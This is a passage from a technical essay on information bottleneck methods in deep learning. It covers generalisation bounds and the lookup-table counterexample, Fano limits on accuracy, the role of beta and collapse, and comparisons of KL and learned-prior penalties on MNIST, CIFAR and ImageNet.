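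The more serious problem appears when the encoder learns from the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a counterexample that needs only two classes and labels that the input fully determines. It can be illustrated with 10,000 training photographs, half of cats and half of dogs.

1. The encoder stores the training set as a lookup table. For a training photograph it outputs that photograph's label, 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog.
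2. For any other photograph it outputs something unrelated to the animal, such as whether the sum of the pixel values is odd.
3. The code has only two values, so it carries at most 1 bit about the input. This is true on the training set and on all photographs.
4. The decoder reads the label off the code and makes no training errors. On the training set the code carries 1 bit about the label, the maximum, so no encoder scores higher on the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1.
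5. On new photographs the network is right half the time, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

The conjectured bound would allow a gap of at most 1.7 points here. It fails because it depends on the number of decoders but ignores the choice of encoder. A two-value code allows only four decoders, and with a fixed encoder all four would have training errors close to their true errors. But the encoder is a lookup table that can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, and training selected the one that matches the labels.

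The KL penalty doesn't rule out memorisation either. The lookup table could use the clean two-value code with means ±0.97 and σ = 0.24, which has a penalty of about 2 bits, well below the 10 to 100 bits at which Alemi and colleagues got their best results on MNIST.

The encoder in this example can store any table, whereas a real network learns some functions much more easily than others. This bias may well protect it against memorisation, but it comes from the architecture and training procedure, and I(X;Z) does not measure it. Zhang and colleagues had already found that standard image classifiers can fit arbitrary labels, so the protection is at best partial.

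Some older bounds allow a learned encoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found that the bounds by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby and by Vera and colleagues each contain a constant larger than the number of possible inputs. The bounds are therefore informative only when the training set contains practically every possible input several times over, in which case memorising the data in a lookup table does no harm.

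A later version by Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, divides the input space into cells and bounds the gap in cross-entropy by a term that scales as √I(X;Z) · log n / √n, plus others such as a measure of decoder efficiency. They offer this bound as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty, but concede that its constants and its dependence on n may not be the tightest possible. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images, the information in the code followed the gap closely for three simple kinds of stochastic encoder, including the Gaussian encoder of the usual bottleneck.

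### Two theorems, for fixed and learned encoders

The most direct answer to the counterexample is in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, by Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, which proves one theorem for each situation. When the encoder does not depend on the training set, then with high probability

$$\text{gap} \le c_1\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|Y)\ln 2 + c_2}{n}} + \frac{c_3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

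where the three c's grow at most logarithmically with n. This differs from the conjecture in two ways. The information enters linearly instead of as an exponent, and the residual information I(X;Z|Y) replaces I(X;Z). The second change matters because, of the two, only the residual information can reach zero in a code that predicts the label well. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* constructs encoders with the same I(X;Z) and different residual information, so the total alone cannot rank them.

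The proof starts from the typical set of codes for each label. A new input's code falls outside this set with probability of order 1/√n, so these codes add little to the gap. For codes inside the set, the network in effect learns from the training data how often each code occurred with each label. The distance between these counts and the true frequencies scales as √(log K / n), where K is the number of typical codes. K is about 2^I(X;Z|Y), so log K is proportional to the residual information. This proof counts only the clusters, whereas the conjecture came from counting every way of labelling them.

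The c's can be large when the codes outnumber the training examples. Suppose a fixed encoder sorts photographs into 2²⁰ equally likely codes, and each code is assigned one of two labels at random. With 60,000 training examples, the residual information is 19 bits and the square root in the bound is about 1.5%. A decoder that memorises the labels of the codes it has seen makes no training errors. But it has seen the codes of only 5.6% of new photographs and must guess the rest, so it is wrong on 47% of new photographs. If the theorem holds, the c's must make up the difference, a factor of about 30. The exponential bound exceeds 100% here, which is uninformative but not misleading. The linear form therefore describes what happens with a fixed encoder as the training set grows, but does not show how many examples a 20-bit code needs.

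One of the c's also grows with H(Z|X,Y), the randomness left in the code once the input and label are known. This entropy is zero for a deterministic encoder, but in a bottleneck that samples its code at test time, the noise that lowers I(X;Z) raises it.

The theorem fits transfer learning, where someone takes an encoder trained on other data, freezes it, and trains only the last layers on a new task. For an encoder trained on the same data, the bound needs another term. With φ for the encoder, S for the training set and l for the layer that provides the code, it is roughly

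$$\text{gap} \lesssim \min_{l}\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z_l|Y) + I(\phi_l;S)}{n}}$$

The added term is the information in the weights of the layers up to l. The proof finds a set of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders that almost certainly contains the one training will produce. It applies the fixed-encoder theorem to every encoder in the set and allows for the chance that the bound fails for any one of them. This adds the logarithm of the number of encoders, which is I(φ;S) ln 2.

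The lookup table no longer contradicts the bound. Its weights encode thousands of individual photographs, so they hold well over 10,000 bits about the training set. With n = 10,000, the square root in the bound is above 0.8, which allows a gap of 50 points.

The minimum over layers reflects a trade-off. Deeper codes carry less information about the input, but the weights that produce them contain more information about the training set. At the output layer, the code term disappears, leaving only the information that all the weights contain about the training set, as in older bounds that don't involve codes. Compressing the code can therefore lead to a small generalisation gap, but it isn't necessary for one.

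The KL penalty in the variational bottleneck limits only the information in the code, while other methods limit what the weights store. For example, Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, derives a training method that limits how much information the weights hold about wrong labels.

Later work applies the split between encoder and predictor to language models. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses a published bound for networks split this way to derive an objective for training a model's written reasoning, which it treats as the code. Its proof needs a separate lemma to limit the information between the model's parameters and the data, because the penalty on the reasoning text does not limit it.

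### Measurements on several hundred networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested whether these quantities predict the gap in practice. In one study they trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, with only 50 training points each. The networks differed in width, weight decay, random seed and choice of training points. A constraint held the estimated I(X;Z) of every network near 1.5, about half the value unconstrained networks reached. They discarded the 36 networks with training accuracy below 85% and analysed the other 180. To estimate the information in the weights, they fitted a Gaussian to the weights that each network passed through late in training.

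The other study trained 540 ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, without any constraints. Because these networks are deterministic, the study added noise to their codes afterwards, only to make the information measurable. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the gap in loss.

| Measure | 180 small networks, Pearson | 540 CIFAR-10 networks, Pearson | 540 CIFAR-10 networks, rank |
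|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the code | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Residual information | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information in the weights | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Best sum of code and weights | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the code measures and the sum are each the smallest value across five layers, as the theorem requires. The row for the weights covers the whole network.

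The small networks give weak support to the theorem. The best measure, with a correlation of 0.41, accounts for about 17% of the variation in the gap, against 14% for the information in the code alone. The two correlations differ by 0.04, and each has a standard error of about 0.06. The best sum also depends on a rescaling. The estimate for the weights was much larger than the one for the code, so Kawaguchi and colleagues multiplied the weight estimate by a factor that gave both the same average. Without that factor, the sum correlated at 0.02, the same as the weights alone. The theorem adds the two quantities in bits, with no such factor.

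The constraint held the networks' information only approximately constant, and it applied to an estimate computed on the training points. The correlations in the table use a different estimate, computed on 500 new points. The correlation of 0.37 for the code alone therefore comes from variation that the constraint missed.

On CIFAR-10, the case for adding the information in the weights to the information in the code depends on how one summarises the layers. Averaged over layers, the information in the code has a rank correlation of 0.85, almost the same as the best sum. Its Pearson correlation is only 0.21, so it ranks the networks correctly but the relationship is far from linear. The sum reaches 0.85 with the minimum across layers, but only 0.28 with the average. Taking the minimum follows the theorem, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

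These correlations show that ordinarily trained networks with less information in their codes tend to have smaller gaps, but not that penalising that information would shrink the gap. The 540 networks differed in architecture, weight decay, batch size, training subset and seed, and none had a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, for example, could reduce both the gap and the information in the code without either affecting the other. In the same work, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained another 216 networks on the five-class problem and estimated the information by sorting each unit's activity into ten bins. When they added an information bottleneck penalty, the information in the code became a worse predictor of the gap. Perhaps the networks lowered the measured quantity in ways that did not improve generalisation, or perhaps the penalty left too little variation among the networks for a strong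 correlation.

Two studies from 2026 find a less consistent relationship. One of them, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, compared the information in each layer at the end of training with validation accuracy. The rank correlation was significantly positive in some groups of networks and significantly negative in others, and many of these correlations exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. Whether compressed layers went with better accuracy depended on the architecture and the data set.

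Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, trained about 500 models of eight architectures on five data sets of images and text. Some used Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, and others used dropout with Gaussian noise. They asked whether low mutual information goes with tight clusters, in which all inputs of a class have nearly the same code. In their toy model, a code can carry little information about the input because the means for one class lie close together or because the noise is large, but only the first produces tight clusters. In the trained networks, mutual information and the clustering measure had a negative, non-linear correlation, which became positive in some training set-ups. To get enough variation, they had to include models that overfitted or underfitted slightly. They suspect that generalisation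 drives both quantities, in which case neither kind of compression would cause a small generalisation gap.

### Infinite information and vacuous bounds

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is above 100%. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, argue that bounds based on mutual information, including those of Kawaguchi and colleagues, are vacuous in most reasonable settings. Their clearest case is a deterministic encoder with continuous input, where the mutual information is typically infinite and so is the bound. They add that experiments have found no consistent relation between mutual information and the generalisation gap. The 2026 results support that claim, but it understates the CIFAR-10 study, which found a strong relation.

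Their earlier paper, *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024), raises a further objection that applies even when the information is finite. If a code puts cats on one side of a line and dogs on the other, a reversible scrambling can mix the two thoroughly. The scrambled code carries the same number of bits, but a simple decoder can no longer read it. I(X;Z) therefore cannot reflect how simple the encoder or the decision boundary is.

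Kawaguchi and colleagues had anticipated the problem of infinite information. On a digital computer, inputs and codes take finitely many values, so the information is finite. For continuous codes, they group the codes into bins and use the information in the binned code, which is also finite. The bound then grows by 2C, where C is the most that binning can change the loss on any input. Widening the bins lowers the information but raises C, so choosing convenient bins is not enough to make the bound small. This answers an older complaint that measured compression depends on the bin size. They prove similar results for noise added to the code and for other common estimators.

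Binning the code makes the bound finite, but not necessarily small. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the code, the bin radius shrinks in proportion to 1/(L√n), where n is the number of training examples. In a code with 256 components, each halving of the bin width can add up to 256 bits, until every input has its own bin and the code carries all the information about the input. The information in the weights is a greater obstacle. Even with all constants set to 1, a bound for 50,000 examples is vacuous unless the information in the code and the information in the weights total less than about 72,000 bits. A million 32-bit weights can hold up to 32 million bits.

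The objection that I(X;Z) is infinite applies less to a variational bottleneck that keeps its noise, because the KL penalty is finite and is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Adilova and colleagues prove that the information is also finite in networks with continuous dropout, for common smooth activation functions as well as the ReLU units that earlier work covered. The problem returns when the bottleneck runs without its noise.

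### Describing the training and test codes together

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace mutual information with a description length. They imagine a second sample of n examples drawn from the same source as the n training examples, and consider the codes of all 2n inputs together. They then choose a prior Q over this whole list of codes. The description length is the average KL divergence from the encoder to the prior:

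$$\mathrm{MDL}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_1,\dots,z_{2n}\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{2n})\,\|\,Q(z_1,\dots,z_{2n})\big)$$

The average is over both samples and over the encoders that training produces. Unlike the fixed prior of the usual bottleneck, Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the trained encoder. However, it must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the codes of two inputs with the same label does not change the probability under Q. Q therefore cannot depend on whether a cat image is from the training set or the test set. If the encoder treats training and test images differently, no symmetric prior fits well, and the description length is large.

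For a deterministic encoder, the best symmetric prior gives equal probability to every label-preserving rearrangement of the codes, so the description length is the logarithm of the number of distinct rearrangements. The lookup table gives the right code to all training photographs and half of the test photographs, so a quarter of the codes in each class are wrong. Specifying which ones are wrong takes about 1.6 bits per training example, or 16,000 bits for 10,000 training photographs. An encoder that has learned to recognise cats and dogs gives every photograph the right code, so there is only one arrangement and the description length is zero. I(X;Z) is about 1 bit for both encoders.

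In their 2024 paper, Sefidgaran and colleagues bounded the expected gap by a quantity that scales as √(MDL/n). The 2025 paper gives a tighter bound, which is easiest to read when the training error is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \lesssim \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(Q) + \log n}{n}$$

A small extra term covers chance differences between the label proportions of the two samples. With 50,000 examples, ten classes and a description length of 500 bits, the older bound is about 14% and the newer one about 1%. The lookup table uses 1.6 bits per example, which puts both bounds above 100%, so they are consistent with its gap of 50 points.

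The proof first replaces the encoder's distribution with Q, which adds an MDL(Q) term to the bound. Under Q, shuffling codes between training and test examples that share a label doesn't change any probability. A decoder can therefore do better on the training half only by chance, and counting the shuffles bounds how much better it is likely to do. The argument works for any decoder, so the bound depends only on the encoder.

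A rounded version of the bound covers deterministic encoders. It replaces the encoder with a coarser one and adds ε, the largest change this may make to the expected generalisation gap. Kawaguchi's binning uses the same idea but requires the loss to change little on every input, whereas here only an average has to change little. Codes that cluster tightly around a few centres take few bits to describe after rounding, so this version can also account for the observed link between geometric clustering and generalisation.

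The description length can't be calculated during training because it depends on test examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues compare the two bounds for CIFAR-10 over a range of description lengths. The newer bound is tighter, but the comparison doesn't show where a trained network would fall in that range. Their penalty uses only the part of the bound that concerns the training set. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians for each class, learned during training, and they update it slowly and add noise to make it roughly symmetric. In their image-classification tests, this penalty gave better accuracy than the standard KL penalty.

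Dropping the test half removes the part that exposes memorisation. On the training photographs alone, the lookup table gives every cat one code and every dog another, and a prior with one narrow component per class fits those codes with almost no penalty. The practical penalty would penalise the lookup table as little as Fischer's would. The practical penalty's better accuracy must come from something else, such as the shape the mixture gives to the codes.

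### A description of the weights

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, accept the counterexample and look for a measurable version of Kawaguchi's weight term. They start with the mutual information between all the training inputs and all their codes, where the encoder may depend on the sample. This is at most the information that a fixed encoder would give plus the information that the encoder itself contains about the inputs. If the weights take finitely many values, the average length of any lossless description of them is an upper bound on the second term, so this correction is small for a network whose weights have a short description.

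Yang and colleagues use an old idea from data compression to estimate the description length of a network's weights without writing out the weights. Two people have the same training inputs, untrained network and training procedure, but only one has the labels, which she sends to the other in blocks. Before each block is sent, both people train the network on the labels already sent, and its predictions determine how many bits the next block needs. Once all the labels have arrived, the receiver can train the same final network. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the labels using the final network's predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. They also use that length to bound the generalisation gap. On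 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the gap.

That is higher than anything in Kawaguchi's studies, but part of it comes from how the regret is calculated. Each block's labels are new to the network that predicts them, so their code length is in effect a test loss for a network trained on less data. Subtracting the final training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap, averaged over the course of training. The lookup table would have a high regret, because it predicts each new block no better than chance. Encoding 10,000 labels would therefore take at least 10,000 bits, while the final network would fit them all with zero loss. The regret detects memorisation that a one-bit code conceals, but it is a property of the whole training run, and adding a KL penalty on the code does not directly reduce it.

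## Accuracy at different penalty strengths in image classification

A strong enough KL penalty has to reduce accuracy, because the code must carry the label to the decoder. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. If the code carries less information than this, some errors are unavoidable.

### How many bits a classifier needs

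Fano's inequality gives the lowest error rate that a given budget allows. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, apply it to the hidden layers of a classifier. With P for the probability of an error and C for the number of classes, it reads

$$h(P) + P\log_2(C-1) \ge H(Y|Z), \qquad h(P) = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains after we know the code. The left-hand side is the most uncertainty that an error rate of P can leave. Someone who has the network's guess still needs to learn whether it is wrong, which takes h(P) bits on average, and, if it is, which of the other C − 1 classes is right.

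Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the code may carry 1 bit.

1. The entropy of the label is 3.32 bits.
2. The code carries at most 1 bit about the input, so it carries at most 1 bit about the label. At least 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain.
3. At an error rate of 42%, the left-hand side is 0.98 + 0.42 × 3.17 = 2.31 bits, which is just too little. The error rate must therefore be slightly above 42%.

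The same calculation for other budgets gives the following.

| Information in the code (bits) | Lowest possible error, ten equal classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.4% |
| 3.32 | 0% |

A code that gives the right class for 58% of images and a random wrong class for the rest carries 1 bit and reaches this floor. Other 1-bit codes do much worse. If the code indicates only which of two groups of five classes the image belongs to, the decoder is wrong 80% of the time. If the code gives the class for 30% of images and is blank for the rest, the decoder is wrong 63% of the time. All three codes leave 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so with an ideal decoder they have the same cross-entropy and the same score on the bottleneck objective. Under a tight budget, accuracy therefore depends on which code training finds as well as on the number of bits.

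A network needs a KL penalty above 3.32 bits to distinguish ten classes perfectly, because the penalty includes the mismatch between the prior and the true distribution of codes.

### Why changing β does not trace the trade-off

For most image data sets, changing β in the exact bottleneck objective does not select different points on a smooth trade-off between bits and accuracy, even though the floor suggests it would.

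Let F(r) be the most information about the label that a code can carry if it carries r bits about the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues work out this curve for the case where the input fully determines the label. The curve rises with slope 1 up to r = H(Y), because every bit can be about the label, and is flat after that, because there is no more label information to add. The objective is the maximum of F(r) − βr. With ten equally likely classes and β = 0.3, each bit up to 3.32 adds 1 to the score and subtracts 0.3, and each further bit only subtracts 0.3, so the best code carries 3.32 bits. The same is true for any β strictly between 0 and 1, including 0.01 and 0.9. At β = 0, all codes on the flat part score the same, and at β = 1, all codes on the rising part score the same as a constant code.

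The labels in an image classification training set are usually a fixed function of the images, because each image usually appears only once and so has exactly one label, even if human annotators would disagree about it or the label is wrong. If the labels differ from a fixed function of the input by a small amount ε, the best codes for all values of β still lie within a distance of order ε log(1/ε) of the corner of the information bottleneck curve.

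Penalising the square of I(X;Z) recovers the rest of the curve. On the rising part, one more bit still adds 1 to the score, but the penalty now rises by 2βr, where r is the number of bits already used. The best value of r is 1/(2β) up to the corner, so different values of β select different points.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST with a code of two components and fixed Gaussian noise, using the pairwise-distance estimate of I(X;Z) in place of the KL penalty. For each β they trained 20 networks and kept the one with the best objective. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of code:

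- at β = 0, spread-out clusters that carried about 11.5 bits about the training images;
- for β above 0 and up to about 0.45, ten compact clusters, one for each digit, at the corner of the curve;
- for larger β, a single cluster, which is collapse.

In theory, collapse should occur at β = 1, and Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. With the squared penalty, the number of clusters fell gradually, from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The intermediate codes give poor accuracy. At β = 0.5, one of the three clusters held eight different digits, and the other two held the 1s and the 7s. A decoder given this code can classify less than a third of the images correctly. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently, because the objective scores groupings of the same size equally.

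The KL penalty does select different codes at different β. Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, derived the best code for an approximation of the variational loss, in which a quadratic function replaces the logarithm of the decoder's probability. For d equally common classes and a linear decoder, the code needs d − 1 components, and an image with label y should get

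$$\mu = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;L\Big(y-\tfrac{1}{d}\Big), \qquad \sigma^2=\beta$$

Here y is the one-hot class label, and L is a fixed matrix that spaces the class means equally far apart. As β rises, the means move toward zero and the noise grows toward that of the prior. At β = 1 the layer collapses, giving every image the same distribution of codes.

In this solution the code depends on the image only through its class, so for ten classes it carries at most 3.32 bits at any β. The closed formula gives a KL penalty of ½(d − 1) log₂(1/β) bits. For ten classes that is 4.5 bits at β = 0.5 and 15 bits at β = 0.1, so at β = 0.1 the penalty exceeds the information in the code by more than 11 bits. In this idealised case, β controls how blurred the class clusters are, but the code holds no detail about individual images beyond their class at any β. The approximation is accurate only for codes near zero,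 so these figures become unreliable when β is small.

When accuracy is plotted against β for a variational bottleneck, some of the change comes from the information the code loses, and some comes from the Gaussian prior and from how close training gets to the best code.

### MNIST and the U-shaped error curve

Alemi and colleagues first tested the KL penalty on MNIST, without adding distorted copies of the images to the training set. Their network misclassified 1.38% of the 10,000 test images without regularisation and 1.13% with β = 0.001, a difference of 25 images. The same architecture had an error of 1.34% with dropout, 1.36% with a penalty on overconfident predictions, and 1.40% with label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels. The paper that proposed the confidence penalty had reported 1.17% with it on this architecture, and Alemi and colleagues attribute the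 difference to slightly different settings. The bottleneck's lead over its best rival is 21 images or only 4, depending on whose figures one uses. Chance alone would move a count of about 113 errors by about 10. Alemi and colleagues call the method a decent regulariser and do not claim it is the best.

"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" trains on all 60,000 MNIST training images, including those usually held out for validation, and plots test error against β. If β = 0.001 was chosen from that plot, the reported test error of 1.13% is slightly optimistic, because the test set helped to select the setting.

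Test error follows a U-shaped curve as β increases, with the best results between 0.001 and 0.01. When β is very small, the network is nearly deterministic and overfits, so its test error is higher than its training error. Lowering β in this range increased the code's information about the training labels, but not necessarily about the test labels. Error rises steeply once β exceeds about 0.01, where Alemi and colleagues estimated that the code held less than the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten classes.

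The curve depends partly on whether each prediction comes from a single sampled code or from an average over several. Alemi and colleagues compared one sample with 12. Averaging cannot raise the expected cross-entropy because, as Kirsch and colleagues explain, the average loss on single samples is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two codes sampled for the same image give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20 nats, but the averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If all samples give the same prediction, averaging does not change the loss.

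In the MNIST experiments, averaging helped at intermediate β, and the gain faded at roughly the values where the network performed best. Alemi and colleagues suggest that this could be used to choose β from the training set alone, but they did not study it extensively.

### Collapse

To see the effect of β, Alemi and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional code and drew an ellipse for each of 1,000 test images, covering 95% of that image's codes. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, ellipses for the same digit overlapped heavily, but the digits were still separate enough for good predictions. Beyond a critical value of β, all the ellipses lay on top of one another. The KL penalty is then zero, and the decoder can do no better than always guess the most common class, which gives an error of about 90% on MNIST.

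The error of the 256-component network rose steeply once β exceeded 0.01, while the two-component network still worked at β = 0.1. In theory, neither should collapse before β reaches 1 if the labels are a fixed function of the input.

The likely explanation is the size of the penalty at the start of training. With the small initial noise that Alemi and colleagues used, each component adds about 4.5 nats to the penalty before it is multiplied by β. At β = 0.1, a code with 256 components therefore adds about 115 nats to the loss, while a code with two components adds only 0.9. The cross-entropy of a network that guesses among ten classes is 2.3 nats, so with 256 components gradient descent may pull every code toward the prior before the decoder has learned to use any of them. If this explanation is right, the critical value of β depends on the size of the code and the initial noise, and raising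 β gradually during training should allow larger values.

Collapse can also come early because, for some values of β below 1, the best code is independent of the input. Kudo and colleagues cite a proof of this by Wu and colleagues, who also proposed an algorithm for estimating the usable range of β.

### ImageNet features

For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues used Inception ResNet V2, an existing network already trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,536 numbers, the activations just before the network's final layer. They then trained two new layers of 1,024 units, a noisy code with 1,024 components, and a linear decoder on top of these frozen features.

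| Network | Validation accuracy | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.4% | none |
| New layers, no noise | 78.75% | none |
| New layers, noisy code, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| New layers, noisy code, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

The bottleneck network was 1.37 percentage points more accurate than the matched network without noise, a difference of about 690 of the 50,000 validation images. It was 0.28 points less accurate than the original network, whose final layer is a simple linear classifier on the same features. Alemi and colleagues think inadequate training or poorly chosen settings explain the shortfall.

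The comparison shows that the penalty can undo damage from overfitting. Adding two large layers to good features lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, and the penalty recovered most of that loss. The comparison does not show that a bottleneck improves a well-tuned ImageNet classifier. The experiment also gives little evidence about memorisation in the lower layers, because the frozen network had already learned from the same images and labels, and the penalty could not change its weights.

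Fano's inequality implies that an accuracy of 80.12% over 1,000 equally common classes requires the code to carry at least 7.3 bits about the label. The KL penalty of 45 bits is an upper limit, so the code carried between 7.3 and 45 bits of information.

### Room for the label, and room for the image

A bottleneck would be most useful against memorisation if the code had enough bits for the label but too few to identify a training image. With n training images in C classes, identifying an image takes log₂(n/C) more bits than encoding the label, where n/C is the number of images per class.

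On MNIST this range runs from 3.3 to 15.9 bits, and on ImageNet from about 10 to about 20. The most accurate ImageNet setting, at 45 bits, is far above the upper limit. On MNIST, the penalty was about 10 bits at β = 0.01, which is within the range, but several times larger at β = 0.001, the setting that gave 1.13% error.

A penalty that leaves the code enough information to classify images, but too little to identify every one, gives only partial protection against memorisation. Fano's inequality also limits how often the exact training image can be identified, with the number of images n replacing the number of classes C. If a code carries 10 bits about MNIST's 60,000 training images, the exact image can still be identified from it up to 69% of the time. Most images become hard to identify only when the code is limited to about 3.3 bits, the amount needed for the label.

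In Kudo and colleagues' solution, a code that identifies only the class can have a penalty of 15 bits, so a large penalty does not prove that the network has given each image its own code.

### One training run for every β

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed to sweep over β and to make the penalty more effective. Kudo and colleagues used their formula for the best code to avoid retraining for each value of β.

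1. Train a network h(x) with a squared-error loss to output L(y − 1/d), the position that the formula assigns to the image's class. This loss does not involve β.
2. Choose any β between 0 and 1, set the mean of the code to √(1 − β) h(x) and its variance to β, and scale the decoder's fixed weights by √(1 − β).
3. To try another β, repeat the second step. No further training is necessary.

The quadratic approximation limits how confident the network can be. With three classes, the ideal model would give the correct class a probability of only 91%. Kudo and colleagues correct this by rescaling the decoder's outputs so that the ideal model reaches 99.7%. On MNIST, their single run took 439 seconds, compared with 528 seconds for one run of an ordinary variational bottleneck. Training a separate ordinary bottleneck for each of the 15 values of β in their experiments would therefore take more than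 two hours.

The comparison covers accuracy on four image collections and a set of heart recordings. For each bottleneck method, the table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, across the values of β tested.

| Data set | No penalty | KL penalty | Squared KL penalty | Pairwise bound | Single run, β = 0 | Single run, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.52 | 98.74 | 98.61 | 97.94 | 98.73 | 98.73 |
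| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.29 | 90.28 | 90.16 | 88.69 | 90.28 | 90.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.94 | 87.19 | 87.35 | 87.61 | 86.53 | 86.55 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.13 | 93.34 | 93.58 | 93.79 | 94.16 | 94.20 |
| Heart rhythms | 91.81 | 91.57 | 91.46 | 91.36 | 92.06 | 92.07 |
| Average | 92.14 | 92.22 | 92.23 | 91.88 | 92.35 | 92.38 |

The ordinary KL penalty improved accuracy on MNIST and SVHN, made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the heart recordings. Its average gain was 0.08 points, even with 15 attempts to find a good β. Squaring the penalty, which in theory fixes the problem with fixed labels, made almost no difference to accuracy. The pairwise bound, which estimates the information more tightly by avoiding the slack from a fixed prior, did slightly worse on average.

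The single-run method gives the clearest evidence that something other than compression can produce the gain. Its accuracy was 92.35% at β = 0, where the code has no noise and the penalty has no weight, and only 92.38% at the best β. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the quadratic approximation acts as a regulariser by limiting confidence, as label smoothing does. Because β plays no part in training, the network h is the same for every β. Anything its weights have memorised is still there, and a larger β only masks it with noise.

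The penalty had a much larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. Kudo and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Across the five data sets, this error was 6.0% without a penalty and 1.7% with the KL penalty. This improvement can shrink the generalisation gap in loss while accuracy stays the same. But temperature scaling, which divides the outputs of a trained network by one fitted number, reduced the error to 1.6%. Temperature scaling cannot remove what the network has memorised, so better calibration is poor evidence of less memorisation. The single-run method had the lowest error, 1.0%, with β fitted on held-out data after training.

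### Learned priors

Sefidgaran and colleagues obtained larger gains with their learned mixture of Gaussians for each class. An input's penalty is

$$-\log\sum_m \alpha_m \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,Q_m)\big)$$

where the Q's are the Gaussians for the input's class and the α's are their weights. An input pays little if its code is close to any one of them. Photographs of cats indoors and outdoors could form two clusters, for example, whereas a single Gaussian would charge for the distance between them.

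For each batch, the algorithm assigns every code to the Gaussians of its class, with more weight on the closer ones, and then moves each Gaussian a small step toward the average of the codes assigned to it. In the version Sefidgaran and colleagues tested, the penalty measures the distance between means on a fixed scale, regardless of the encoder's noise. The penalty therefore no longer bounds the information in the code the decoder receives.

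The table gives the best test accuracy across values of β, in per cent, averaged over five runs. CNN4 is a small convolutional network, INTEL is a dataset of images, and USPS is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Network and data | No penalty | KL penalty | One prior per class | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN4, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| CNN4, USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
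| CNN4, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. The standard KL penalty added between 0.3 and 1.4 points, and the mixture prior added between 1.5 and 6.9. The gains were largest where the network without a penalty was weakest. These baselines are not strong. The convolutional network that Kudo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 87.9% without a penalty, more than ResNet18 reached here with any penalty. A regulariser has more to correct in a badly overfitted network, so gains of this size may not carry over to a well-tuned one.

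Choosing the best test accuracy over β also favours every method that has a β, because the network without a penalty has only one result, while the others have one for each value in the sweep. This could explain some of the smallest gains, such as the 0.3 points for the KL penalty on INTEL, but is unlikely to explain the 6.9 points for the mixture prior.

### Small training sets

The more recent experiments in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* compare four versions of the same network: no penalty, the standard KL penalty, a KL penalty toward a separate prior for each class, and both penalties. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, and repeats the main comparisons with ten random seeds.

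On BloodMNIST, a dataset of small blood cell images in eight classes, the two penalties together raised accuracy from 92.90% to 94.52% with the full training set of 11,959 images. With only 160 training images, the gain was much larger, from 63.49% to 72.22%. With 32 images, or four per class, accuracy rose from 45.31% to 48.72%. Each penalty alone also improved accuracy in all three settings.

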